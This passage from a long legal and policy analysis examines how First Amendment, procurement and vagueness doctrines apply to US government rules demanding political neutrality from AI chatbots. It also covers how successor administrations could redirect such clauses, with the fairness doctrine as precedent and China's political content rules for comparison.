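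The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive answer to that question. In March a federal court in California applied First Amendment scrutiny to a claim by xAI, but that doesn't establish that every answer from Grok is protected. In August a court in San Jose protected platforms' decisions to block speech but not their recommendations, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling. If another court applied that distinction to chatbots, a developer's decision to refuse certain requests might have more protection than its model's answers.

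There are two main arguments that the First Amendment protects model outputs. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies partly on developers' right to editorial control, because they choose the training data, the aims of post-training and the limits on what a model will say. The other argument is based on users' right to read the outputs. At a panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold pointed out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no First Amendment rights himself. Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC agreed on the same panel that the main danger is government control over what people may read, but said that many of the choices developers make are not expressive.

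In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) argue that a chatbot's words do not deserve the protection given to human speech. They consider text that no person chose to be a product, and think its maker should be responsible for it. They also accuse companies of taking inconsistent positions. xAI told the court in its Colorado lawsuit that every choice in building Grok was expressive, but it blamed a code update when Grok praised Hitler.

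Their argument works better for a lawsuit over harm than for a law about political balance. A court can make a company pay for a chatbot's dangerous advice without deciding which opinions the public may hear, but a neutrality law would require that decision. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in *Garcia* by a free-speech group, warns that leaving AI output unprotected would give government "almost limitless power" over what models may tell people. This slightly exaggerates the risk, because the Supreme Court held in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) that government generally may not single out viewpoints even within categories of speech it is free to ban, such as threats. Still, a developer would much rather not have to rely on that rule.

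In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being has made a protected choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to decide what counts. Her question poses a problem for neutrality rules such as Trump's order, which targets judgments that developers encode intentionally. A deliberate choice to make a model argue for one side is the clearest case of a developer expressing a view. A slant absorbed from training text is less clearly the developer's speech, but the order largely doesn't cover it.

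In his order on state AI laws, Trump objected to requiring models to alter truthful outputs. If states may not require this, Congress and federal agencies probably may not either, since the First Amendment limits all of them.

A general neutrality law would therefore probably fail, although *Garcia* makes this less certain than it would be for a newspaper. The government would have a much better case against a company that made a specific false claim in its advertising, such as that nobody had instructed its chatbot to favour a politician when somebody had, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A claim that the chatbot is "neutral" would be harder to prove false.

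### Buying a model or funding speech

The government has more freedom when it spends its own money. Edwards (2025), writing about restrictions on university funding, distinguishes several legal categories that people often confuse, including the government's own speech, private speech that it subsidises, and unconstitutional conditions, which require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. The outcome of a case about a chatbot would depend largely on which category applied.

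When the government speaks for itself, it may take sides. The Energy Department, for example, can publish a leaflet recommending insulation without printing the case against it. What a chatbot says on the department's website, under its name, may also count as government speech, but that depends partly on how much control the government exercises. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the city had let private groups raise flags outside city hall with almost no review, so the Supreme Court held that the flags were not the city's speech and that it could not exclude a Christian one. A department therefore has a stronger claim that a chatbot's answers are its own speech if it approves the chatbot's instructions and tests its answers than if it installs a commercial model and does neither. The claim is weaker still for a research tool that staff use privately, because the public never sees what it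 writes.

The government can also define what it is paying for, so it doesn't have to prove that every answer is its own speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld a rule that clinics could not counsel patients about abortion within a federally funded family-planning project, though they could still do so in a separate programme with other money. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, considers Trump's order permissible under the same distinction, treating its Unbiased AI Principles as product specifications, much like a requirement that a printer be able to print in colour.

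The government cannot rely on *Rust* to control every exchange it pays for. In *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down a rule that stopped federally funded lawyers from challenging welfare laws on behalf of poor clients, because those lawyers spoke for their clients and not for the government. A chatbot that answers questions about insulation is closer to the clinics in *Rust*, while one that helps veterans appeal a denial of benefits would be closer to the lawyers. A clause that stopped the veterans' chatbot from raising certain arguments would therefore be harder to defend.

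*National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) supports both sides. Congress had told the agency to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for diverse beliefs when awarding grants. Artists argued that these words were vague and invited officials to discriminate. The Court upheld the provision, partly because officials only had to consider these criteria and partly because vague terms matter less when government chooses what to fund than when it punishes people. But it warned that using grants to penalise disfavoured viewpoints would be a different case. FIRE (2026) argues in a brief that officials are now doing this through the agency's more recent plan to carry out Trump's order on "gender ideology".

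Similarly, a government agency buying AI could be allowed to consider political balance but not to use it as a pretext for rejecting one party's views. It can be hard to tell which of these an agency is doing. If it scores a model 60 for "objectivity", a losing bidder may never learn which answers the officials disliked.

### Limits on conditions

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) sets the main limit on such conditions. The government had required organisations that received money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use the money to control what the organisations said outside the funded programme. An organisation can't officially hold one belief during a federal project and the opposite belief the rest of the time, so the requirement also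 restricted its private speech.

Two 1996 Supreme Court decisions protect government contractors' own political expression. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a Kansas trash hauler lost a county contract after criticising the county's commissioners. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, an Illinois city stopped calling a towing company whose owner had refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and had supported his opponent. The Court held that the First Amendment protected both businesses, although neither had a right to permanent government work. The government can still win such a case by showing that its need to run public services efficiently outweighs the contractor's interest in speaking. *Umbehr* left open whether companies bidding for their first contract have the same protection.

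Those cases would help a developer that lost a contract because its chief executive had criticised the president. They would help less if its chatbot had failed a reasonable test of the answers the agency was buying. A chatbot's political slant, unlike a trash hauler's opinions, may affect the quality of the work.

Courts have recently applied these limits to Trump's campaign against speech he considers biased. The closest case is *NPR v. Trump* (2026), about his order to end federal funding for two public broadcasters because, in his view, neither gave a "fair, accurate, or unbiased portrayal of current events". Judge Randolph Moss ruled the order unconstitutional in March (Law Commentary, *Judge Blocks Trump Order to Cut Funding for NPR and PBS*, 2026). Officials make almost the same accusation against AI models. But Trump had cut the broadcasters off from every agency and programme because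 of what they broadcast, while an ordinary neutrality clause concerns one product that an agency is buying. Banning all of a developer's products because officials thought its public chatbot was biased would be much closer to the broadcasters' case.

In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the Trump administration probably violated the First Amendment by canceling academic grants whose recipients seemed to be expressing support for DEI or environmental justice (Volokh 2026, *First Amendment Likely Precludes Trump Administration's Canceling DEI-Promoting Contracts, Ninth Circuit Rules*). A supplier could argue that the same rule bars an agency from canceling a chatbot contract because the chatbot's outputs express those views. The government could answer that a research grant pays scholars to reach their own conclusions, while a purchase gets the government a tool for its own work. That answer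 works well for most office software, but less well for a model that an agency buys for researchers to use as they please.

Other courts have been more willing to accept conditions on contractors. In October 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to block an order requiring contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities", because the challengers had not shown that it probably violated free speech, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. The order targets discriminatory conduct, which government can forbid, so the ruling only modestly supports a clause about what a model writes.

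It may also matter whether Congress or the executive wrote the condition. Most of the leading cases concerned conditions in laws passed by Congress. Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026) argue in *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* that courts should look more closely at conditions the executive invents by itself when it uses money for goals beyond the purposes Congress set. Trump's neutrality order fits this description fairly well, because no statute defines neutrality for AI. But presidents have long set general purchasing policies, and a court could treat a requirement for accurate software as one of them. Because the argument concerns the president's powers, it could succeed even if the clause were compatible with free speech.

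### Pressing a company to change its answers

Officials may criticise a chatbot publicly and try to persuade its developer to change it, but they may not threaten to use their powers to suppress speech they dislike. The Supreme Court applied this distinction unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this would be illegal coercion if true.

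Judges commonly distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering an official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Most of these factors count against Andrew Bailey's letters about chatbots' rankings of Trump. He could enforce the law he cited, and he mentioned legal consequences. His best defence is that a state must be able to investigate false advertising, and that investigations start with requests for documents. But a demand for records can itself be unlawful. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order stopping Texas's attorney general from enforcing a records demand that was probably retaliation for critical reporting.

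Officials can also use contracts as threats. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Funding and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that the government's use of funding to suppress speech at universities such as Harvard violates the same rule as other informal pressure. Smolla's *The First Amendment Under Siege* (2026) also treats unconstitutional conditions and coercion as parts of one campaign. This approach would suit a case where an official left a supplier's contract untouched but mentioned GSA's power to suspend it during a call about the company's public chatbot. The call could be a threat even if no term of the contract applied to the chatbot.

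A written record makes such claims much easier to prove. In *Jenner & Block v. DOJ* (2025), a judge ruled for a law firm that Trump had punished with an executive order, noting that the order "makes no bones about why it chose its target". An official who phones a developer and asks it to "take another look" at an answer leaves much less evidence.

The public is in a weaker position than the company to challenge government pressure in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three because they had not linked specific restrictions on their posts to specific pressure from officials. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started doing so before much of their contact with officials.

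A chatbot user would have the same difficulty. Suppose a developer received Bailey's letter and a month later its chatbot ranked Trump second. The user would have to show that the letter caused the change, even though a new model released in the meantime could also explain it. The user would also need evidence that further pressure was likely before a court would forbid it. Only the developer would know why the ranking changed, and it might not want to disclose the reason.

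### Testing three clauses

These rules produce different results for three clauses that an Energy Department official might write.

| Clause | Wording | Most relevant cases | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered model | "The model supplied to the Department must not systematically favour a political party." | *Rust*, *Finley* | Valid, though an official could still apply it illegally |
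| Public model | "The supplier must not offer any customer a model that systematically favours a political party." | *Alliance for Open Society*, *Moody* | Invalid |
| Named viewpoint | "The model supplied to the Department must not promote DEI." | *Rust*, *Finley*, *NPR* | Uncertain, and dependent on how the department uses the model |

The clause about the delivered model is the government's best case, because it applies to something the department is buying and the supplier can sell a different model to everyone else. Vought's memo is even easier to defend because, as Crowell & Moring notes, it doesn't prohibit any particular LLM.

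Rozenshtein's best argument against his own conclusion is that a developer may be unable to maintain separate models for the government and the public. A rule for the government's model would then also change what the public reads. He thinks the order avoids this problem because it covers only intentional judgments, which a developer can change by fine-tuning a separate version, and because it lets suppliers comply through disclosure.

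Experience since then partly supports Rozenshtein. In a brief supporting Anthropic, FIRE (2026) and four other groups describe a separate version of Claude that the company made for national security customers. This shows that a large developer can serve the government without giving everyone the same product. But Rozenshtein wrote in August 2025, before the Energy Department extended its clause to unintended slant. If the slant comes from training text, a new system prompt may not remove it, and a small supplier may be unable to afford a separate model. Even so, a court would probably want evidence that the supplier could not make a separate version, not just that doing so was expensive.

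The clause about public models has no such defence. It uses a contract for one chatbot to control what the company tells millions of people outside government work. The department might claim that it needs suppliers generally committed to neutrality, since a company that slants its public model might secretly slant the government's too. That risk would justify testing the delivered model more carefully, but not making the company abandon its public position, which the Supreme Court rejected in the HIV funding case.

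The hardest case is a clause that names a viewpoint. If the department is buying a chatbot to speak for it on its website, it can presumably require the chatbot not to promote DEI, just as the next administration can require it to do so. The supplier would reply that the clause singles out one side and that the department is really punishing companies for their views. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticizes Trump's order on similar grounds in an article reprinted by Jewish World Review, but he accepts that the government has latitude over what it buys.

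A judge would probably look at how broadly the department applied the clause. Telling a website chatbot not to advocate DEI policies is a choice about the government's message. Rejecting a research model because it accurately summarises studies of hiring discrimination is harder to explain as a choice about message, and hiding those studies from staff serves no obvious purchasing need. A supplier could use David Sacks's remark that the order was mainly aimed at DEI to help show that officials were targeting a particular view. The remark wouldn't settle the case, because the government is allowed to take sides when it speaks for itself.

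The order's text falls between the delivered-model clause and the named-viewpoint clause. It gives DEI as an example of a dogma but applies the principle to others too. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that the order would in practice make companies conform to the administration's ideology. A court asked to strike down the whole order would probably want evidence of this from enforcement. A supplier would have a much stronger claim if it could show that an agency had penalised references to racism while ignoring equally one-sided answers from a competitor than if it could only point to the preamble.

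### When a clause is too vague

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to be clear enough to give people fair notice of what it forbids and to keep officials from making up the rule as they enforce it. A criminal ban on "ideologically biased" chatbots would almost certainly be too vague, since experts can't agree on a definition of the term and a developer could not know in advance what would be illegal.

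A contract clause can be less precise than a law. The supplier can ask what it means before signing, negotiate, or sell to someone else, and under *Finley* the standards for government spending can be imprecise. A clause becomes harder to defend as the penalties increase. If breaking it can lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act, it starts to resemble a law with a fine more than a customer's preference. A supplier that honestly misunderstood "neutral" should win such a case, but it would still have to pay for its defence.

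Challenges to Trump's DEI rules for contractors show that a vagueness argument can persuade a judge but may not survive appeal. In February 2025, a federal judge in Maryland blocked parts of an anti-DEI order, partly because its terms were too vague, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the following month. In June 2026, 19 states and Washington, D.C., sued over a later order for contractors, calling it unclear, according to Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*. A neutrality clause is at least as vague as a ban on discriminatory DEI activities, because courts have decades of experience deciding what counts as discrimination but almost none deciding whether a chatbot is slanted.

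An agency could remove most of the vagueness by publishing its test and pass mark. For example, it could require that the two prompts in each pair receive equally helpful answers in at least 90% of 500 specified pairs, though this may be a poor measure of neutrality.

### Who can sue, and why suppliers seldom do

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A supplier whose chatbot an agency has suspended can usually show this through lost income. A company that is ready to bid but can't accept the clause may also have standing before an agency punishes it. A developer whose model reaches the government through an integrator has a less direct claim, and would need to show that the agency's action cost it sales or made it change the model.

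A trade association can sue on behalf of its members, as NetChoice did against Texas and Florida, so no single company has to sue in its own name. But associations often challenge a whole rule before anyone has enforced it. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court required NetChoice to show that the unconstitutional uses of each law were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Most uses of a clause about delivered models would probably be legitimate, so a supplier with one clearly unfair suspension might do better than an association challenging the whole clause.

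States can sue if the clause affects them as contractors, which is how the 19 states became involved in the DEI case. Users have a right to receive information, but after *Murthy* they would need to show a specific link between an official's action and an answer they could no longer get.

Even if a plaintiff has standing, the government can argue that the dispute is about a contract and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. In 2025 the Supreme Court largely accepted that argument in emergency rulings on terminated research and education grants. A supplier that wants its chatbot restored quickly would have to show that its claim is based on the Constitution and not on the contract.

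Suppliers have less incentive to sue than users or advocacy groups might hope. Complying with the order may require only sending an agency some documents or changing a system prompt. A lawsuit can last for years and lead to demands for internal records about how the company trained its model, and a competitor can take the contract in the meantime. People also fear retaliation. One critic of the order would speak to Route Fifty only anonymously, "for fear of retribution" (*Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts,'* 2025). Anthropic went to court only after the government had put billions of dollars of its revenue at risk.

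AI companies may have a further reason to avoid a test case. To win, a developer might have to argue that its chatbot's political answers are its own expression, and people suing it over false or dangerous answers could then use that argument against it. OpenAI is already relying on the First Amendment in a lawsuit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she is contesting the defence. A developer could avoid some of this risk by relying on its users' right to receive information instead of claiming every answer as its own opinion. But it would still be asking a judge to decide how the law should classify a chatbot's answers, and that ruling could affect claims worth far more than one government contract.

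## What happens to neutrality rules when power changes hands

Few suppliers are likely to sue over a neutrality clause, so a new president may change these rules before a court does. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029. A president who dislikes Trump's rules could repeal them, or keep them and enforce them against a different political slant. Keeping them is often easier because the contract terms, tests and complaint systems already exist.

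### How easily a successor can change each instrument

The table lists the instruments from easiest to hardest to undo. The times are rough estimates and assume that the new administration makes this a priority.

| Instrument | Steps to undo it | Time | Way to redirect it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs another order | A day | Rewrite a definition or an example |
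| OMB memo | The director issues a new memo or lets the old one lapse | Weeks to a few months | Ask suppliers for different tests |
| Class deviation | The agency's head of procurement withdraws or replaces it | Weeks, or months if the agency consults | Choose new factors to test for |
| Signed contract | The agency negotiates a change, ends the contract or declines to renew it | Two to four months | Interpret the same terms differently |
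| Formal regulation | The agency publishes a proposal, considers comments and publishes a final rule | Usually a year or more | Issue guidance on what the rule means |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress pass a bill and the president signs it | Months to years, if it happens at all | Change which violations to pursue |

Vought's memo expires on 11 December 2027, more than a year before the next inauguration, so Trump's own officials will decide whether to extend it. If they let it expire, Trump's order will still apply, but agencies will have no current guidance on how to carry it out. Clauses that suppliers have already signed will remain in their contracts.

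A class deviation can follow a new order quickly, because GSA allows its deviations to add language that an executive order or OMB memo requires (GSA, 2026). A recent example is Trump's order of 26 March 2026 against "racially discriminatory DEI activities" by contractors. According to GSA's *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations* (2026), the agency's head of procurement approved a clause on 20 April, 25 days after the order. Contracting officers had to put it into new contracts from 27 April and try to add it to existing ones by 24 July, 120 days after the order. GSA's AI clause took about seven months from first draft to final text, mainly because GSA chose to ask for comments twice.

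The government has a great deal of leverage to change a signed contract, even though, unlike with a regulation, it normally needs the supplier's agreement. GSA told its officers that if a contractor refused the DEI clause, they should consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs and, if not, end it for convenience. By June, contractors had begun receiving the changes, according to Fox Rothschild's *Warp Speed Ahead* (2026). Vought likewise told agencies to add neutrality terms to existing LLM contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

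Suppliers on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule have even less room to refuse. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes GSA's March plan to add the draft AI clause to every Schedule contract and give suppliers 60 days to accept it. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned that GSA's officers rarely grant exceptions to such changes and can decline to extend a supplier's contract if it refuses them.

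Signed contracts can also keep a neutrality rule in force after the order behind it is revoked. Suppose the Energy Department signs a five-year chatbot contract with a neutrality clause in 2028, and a new president revokes Trump's order in January 2029. The clause would remain in force until someone changed the contract, and the new president's officials would decide what it meant.

Formal regulation is slower. JD Supra's *The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement Winter Training Conference Recap* explains that in a wider rewrite of federal purchasing rules, agency deviations took effect at once but proposed regulations did not. Officials received more than 2,000 comments on the new wording. Will reports that GSA has not yet set dates for turning its AI clause into a regulation. Once GSA did so, a later administration would have to repeat the process to change the rule and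 give reasons that could survive a lawsuit.

However, the Congressional Review Act lets Congress quickly cancel a recently finished regulation by simple majorities, with the president's signature. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar one without new legislation. In July 2014, President Barack Obama ordered that bidders for large contracts disclose their violations of labour law, and officials finished the regulation in August 2016. Congress cancelled it, and Trump signed the resolution in March 2017, 66 days after taking office. A neutrality regulation finished late in 2028 could be cancelled the same way.

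A statute is the hardest kind of rule to repeal, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. But a president can still change how agencies enforce it. In 1991, for example, Congress wrote into law the limits on hiring tests that screen out one group more than others, but in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from the government.

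### Replacing the named dogma

A new administration could redirect GSA's March 2026 draft clause by changing a few words. Under the draft, suppliers' systems must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". A Democratic administration that inherited the clause could replace the last three words with "Merit-Based Opportunity", a phrase from the title of Trump's January 2025 order against DEI, and leave the rest of the nine pages unchanged. Trump's supporters use the phrase to mean that employers should judge people without regard to race or sex, while many Democrats think it disguises a refusal to deal with existing unfairness.

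A user might now ask a supplier's chatbot why American women earn less than men on average. Economists point to differences in occupation and working hours, the effects of having children, and discrimination, but they disagree about how much each matters. A cautious supplier would worry most about emphasising discrimination under the original wording, but about emphasising women's choices of job and hours under the new wording. It would have to rewrite the guidelines for its raters, repeat some post-training and change the system prompt, even though neither the evidence on pay nor the clause's duty to be truthful had changed.

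While the clause named DEI, the supplier of the hiring tool that scores women lower than men was safer leaving the scores alone. After the change, an official could call the uncorrected scores a product of the "merit" dogma. The supplier could not legally just add points to women's scores, so it would have to look for inputs that lowered those scores without helping to predict performance, such as career breaks, and then retrain and retest the tool.

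Several other terms of the draft would change in effect without a change in wording:

| Term in the March draft | With DEI named | With "Merit-Based Opportunity" named |
|---|---|---|
| No intentionally encoded ideological judgments | An instruction to mention diversity looks like a breach | An instruction to avoid mentioning diversity looks like a breach |
| The government may test with its own benchmarks | Officials look for unrequested references to systemic racism | Officials look for unrequested claims that hiring is already fair |
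| The supplier must report changes that materially increase bias | It reports an update that makes answers more favourable to DEI | It reports an update that makes answers less favourable to DEI |
| The supplier must document known biases and its tests on request | Officials check how it removed DEI | Officials check whether it went too far in removing DEI |

The supplier's old records could become a problem under the second administration. To satisfy the first, it may have written a guideline telling raters to mark down answers that mention unconscious bias, and kept test results showing that the guideline worked. That guideline would now be good evidence that the supplier had intentionally encoded a judgment. A sensible supplier would therefore comply through a separate system prompt, which it could withdraw in minutes, rather than retrain its main model.

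The March draft bound suppliers to later OMB directives, so a new director could have named a different dogma in a memo without changing the clause.

GSA's final clause doesn't name a specific dogma, so officials wouldn't need to change its wording after a change of power. They could stop testing for unrequested support for DEI and start testing for unrequested support for merit-based hiring, because the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" covers both.

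### Reversals on AI and contractor diversity

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that, among other things, told agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed a replacement calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". By the end of January the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, had removed its guidance on biased hiring software from its website, though the law itself stayed in force.

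Biden's main instructions to agencies survived a little longer. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* dates his memo to 28 March 2024 and Trump's replacement to 3 April 2025, just over a year later. Biden's memo had required agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination in systems that affected people's rights and to reduce what they found. The Federation of American Scientists describes how Trump's OMB replaced the memo's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single category, "high-impact". Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* says the revised memos were meant to remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions, but agencies still have chief AI officers and still assess the impact of important systems. Trump's officials mostly changed the purpose of these offices and procedures instead of abolishing them.

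Contractor diversity rules have changed direction more often. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered federal contractors to take affirmative action to hire members of minority groups, and a later amendment added women. In September 2020 Trump banned contractors from teaching certain ideas about race and sex in staff training. A federal judge blocked most of the ban that December, and Biden revoked it on his first day in office, 120 days after Trump signed it. Trump revoked Johnson's order in January 2025 and issued his contractor order in March 2026.

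A contractor that ran a diversity programme throughout this period could therefore have followed federal policy one year and risked its contracts in another. The 2026 clause lets the government bar violators from future work and makes compliance material under the False Claims Act. But the current rule is narrower than the rhetoric around it. *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that Judge Adam Abelson, who refused to block the order in October, read it as forbidding only intentional racial discrimination, which was already illegal.

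Not every new president copies a rival's methods. Biden could have replaced Trump's 2020 training ban with a ban on training that criticised affirmative action, but he didn't. Johnson's order lasted 59 years under presidents of both parties, although any of them could have revoked it with a signature. A weak legal instrument can last for decades if neither party thinks attacking it is worth the trouble.

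### The fairness doctrine, 1949 to 1987

The closest precedent for a neutrality rule that both parties could use is the fairness doctrine, the balance requirement for broadcasters at issue in *Red Lion*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, adopted it in 1949. Anyone could complain to the FCC that a station had neglected one side of a controversial issue, and a station that lost its licence would have to close.

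Democrats used the fairness doctrine against conservative radio in the 1960s. The best-known account is by Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976). Bill Ruder, who had served in John F. Kennedy's Commerce Department, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass" right-wing broadcasters until it became too expensive for them to continue. During the 1964 election, Democratic organisers sent stations 1,035 letters demanding time to reply and, by their own count, obtained 1,678 hours of free airtime. According to an internal report, the airtime was less valuable than the letters' effect in discouraging political broadcasts.

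Richard Nixon's White House also considered using broadcast regulation against the television networks, which it saw as hostile. In October 1969 his aide Jeb Magruder proposed that the FCC officially monitor network news. After meeting network executives in September 1970, another aide, Charles Colson, suggested asking the FCC to rule on how the fairness doctrine applied to presidential broadcasts once the administration had a majority on the commission. He expected this to have an "inhibiting impact on the networks".

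Records from the Democratic effort show letters sent and airtime gained, much of it for political organisers working outside the FCC. The memos from Nixon's aides are better evidence of what they wanted than of what they achieved. Both groups valued the rule for the expense and worry it could cause, and neither needed to change its wording. The doctrine's even-handed text did not prevent partisan use and may have made it easier, since a demand for balance sounds reasonable whoever makes it.

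The FCC's fairness doctrine stayed in force through five changes of party in the White House. In 1987, large majorities in Congress voted to write it into law, but Ronald Reagan vetoed the bill in June and the FCC abolished the doctrine in August. Some conservatives had wanted to keep it because they saw it as their best protection against networks they thought were liberal. Political talk radio, most of it conservative, grew quickly after the repeal. Part of that growth had other causes, such as music moving from AM to FM, but the growth suggests that a rule's effect on what the public hears can fade soon after its repeal.

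An AI neutrality clause could be less dangerous than the fairness doctrine because it applies only to products the government buys, whereas the doctrine covered every licensed station. But it could also be more dangerous, because a supplier that fails a secret test can't read the complaint against it and answer in a public proceeding, as a broadcaster could.

### The argument from reversal

These precedents suggest a practical argument against writing neutrality rules that officials can bend, even for a politician who cares only about their own party. The party gains while it holds power and its opponents gain later. Let *b* be the party's benefit from the rule for each year in power, *c* its cost for each year in opposition, and *p* the chance that the rival holds power in a given year. The average yearly gain is

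(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *c*.

This is positive only if *p* is below *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*). If the party would lose twice as much in opposition as it would gain in power, for example *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the limit is 1 ÷ 3, so the rule benefits the party only if it expects its rival to govern less than a third of the time.

American parties rarely have grounds for such confidence. Between January 1953 and January 2025, Republicans held the White House for 40 years and Democrats for 32. A Republican planning over that period should have estimated *p* at about 44%, and a Democrat at about 56%. With these values of *b* and *c*, the rule would have left Republicans worse off by an average of 0.33 a year and Democrats by 0.67.

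The conclusion depends on *c* being larger than *b*, which nobody has measured. It is plausible, because a party in government already has official channels for reaching the public, while a party in opposition depends more on private ones. If *b* and *c* were equal, the limit would rise to one half, and Republicans in this example would gain slightly from the rule. If slanted chatbots turn out to have little influence on voters, *b* and *c* would both shrink, but the limit would stay the same.

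The argument also assumes that the rival would redirect the rule rather than repeal it. If the rival would repeal it, *c* would be zero and the party would have nothing to fear from writing the rule.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats every year alike, while politicians have short horizons. A party that writes a rule is already in power and can be sure of the benefit until the next election. When Trump signed his order in July 2025, he had about three and a half years left in office. Suppose the rule lasts for those years and one more four-year term, which the rival wins with probability *q*. The total gain is 3.5 + 4 × (1 − 3*q*), which is positive if *q* is below 62.5%. If the party counts the next term half as much as the present one, the limit rises to about 92%. This explains why an administration might write a rule that its own party later regrets. The longer the rule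 is likely to last, the closer the limit gets to one third.

Another objection is that the rival will write such a rule anyway, so holding back achieves nothing. If there is a 50% chance of this, the party's own rule causes only half the harm it can expect in opposition, and the limit rises from 33% to 50%. If the rival is certain to do it, the party might as well go first. Republicans can point to Biden's memo and Colorado's AI act as evidence that Democrats were already putting their own values into rules for AI. But Biden didn't answer Trump's 2020 training ban with one of his own, and Nixon's aides planned to use a doctrine that already existed. An existing rule also spares a successor the work of drafting a clause, building tests and persuading suppliers to accept them.

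Finally, some changes may outlast a repeal. Developers might keep the guidelines they wrote for one administration, and their models might go on giving the same answers under the next. If half of a party's benefit continued while it was in opposition, the limit would rise to 40%. But the rival's changes would last too. If half of the loss they caused continued after the party returned to power, it would cancel the whole yearly benefit of 1, and the party would never gain from the rule on balance. Changes to models probably don't last long, because developers replace models so often. Habits inside companies, such as avoiding a subject that once caused trouble, could last longer.

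| Assumption, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 2 | The rule pays if the rival's chance of power is below |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 33% |
| The rule lasts for 3.5 more years in power and one further term | 62.5% |
| The same, with the further term given half weight | 92% |
| A 50% chance that the rival would write such a rule anyway | 50% |
| Half of the party's own benefit outlasts its time in power | 40% |
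| Half of both parties' effects outlast their time in power | It never pays |

The short-horizon objection is the strongest as a prediction of what politicians will do, but it gives their party no reason to be pleased with the result. It also weakens as January 2029 approaches, because an administration that issued a new clause in mid-2028 would have about six months to use it before a successor might take it over.

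The formula includes only partisan gains and losses, but a neutrality rule may also have a value *v* to a party whoever governs, such as more reliable software for civil servants. With *b* = 1, *c* = 2 and an even chance of power, the average partisan loss is 0.5 a year, so the rule is worth having only if *v* is greater than 0.5. If the definition and the test left officials no room to favour a side, *b* and *c* would both be close to zero, and even a small *v* would make the rule worth having.

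## How other countries control the political content of AI models

China has published a far more precise test of models' political answers than any US agency has. It specifies the number of questions, the sample size and the pass mark, which would have answered some of American suppliers' complaints about GSA's clause. But the test is meant to keep models in line with the Communist Party, so it is a good case for examining whether a precise test protects anyone from the officials behind it. The European Union, India and Brazil have less precise rules, but their officials are accountable to courts and voters.

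### China's rules for public chatbots

Since 15 August 2023, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The twelve official values, which include democracy, patriotism and friendship, would be hard to test for. The prohibitions in the same article of the Measures are more specific. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu quote bans on inciting subversion, "harming the nation's image" and undermining national unity and social stability.

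China requires companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before they release a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia. The rules apply only to services offered to the public, so a company that uses a model internally doesn't have to file.

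The Decoder reports that a harsher draft from April 2023 would have required a government review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version calls for companies to take effective measures towards the government's goals, rather than to meet them in every case. But it kept the political prohibitions, and companies that break them still face penalties under other laws. The CAC can fine a company or shut it down.

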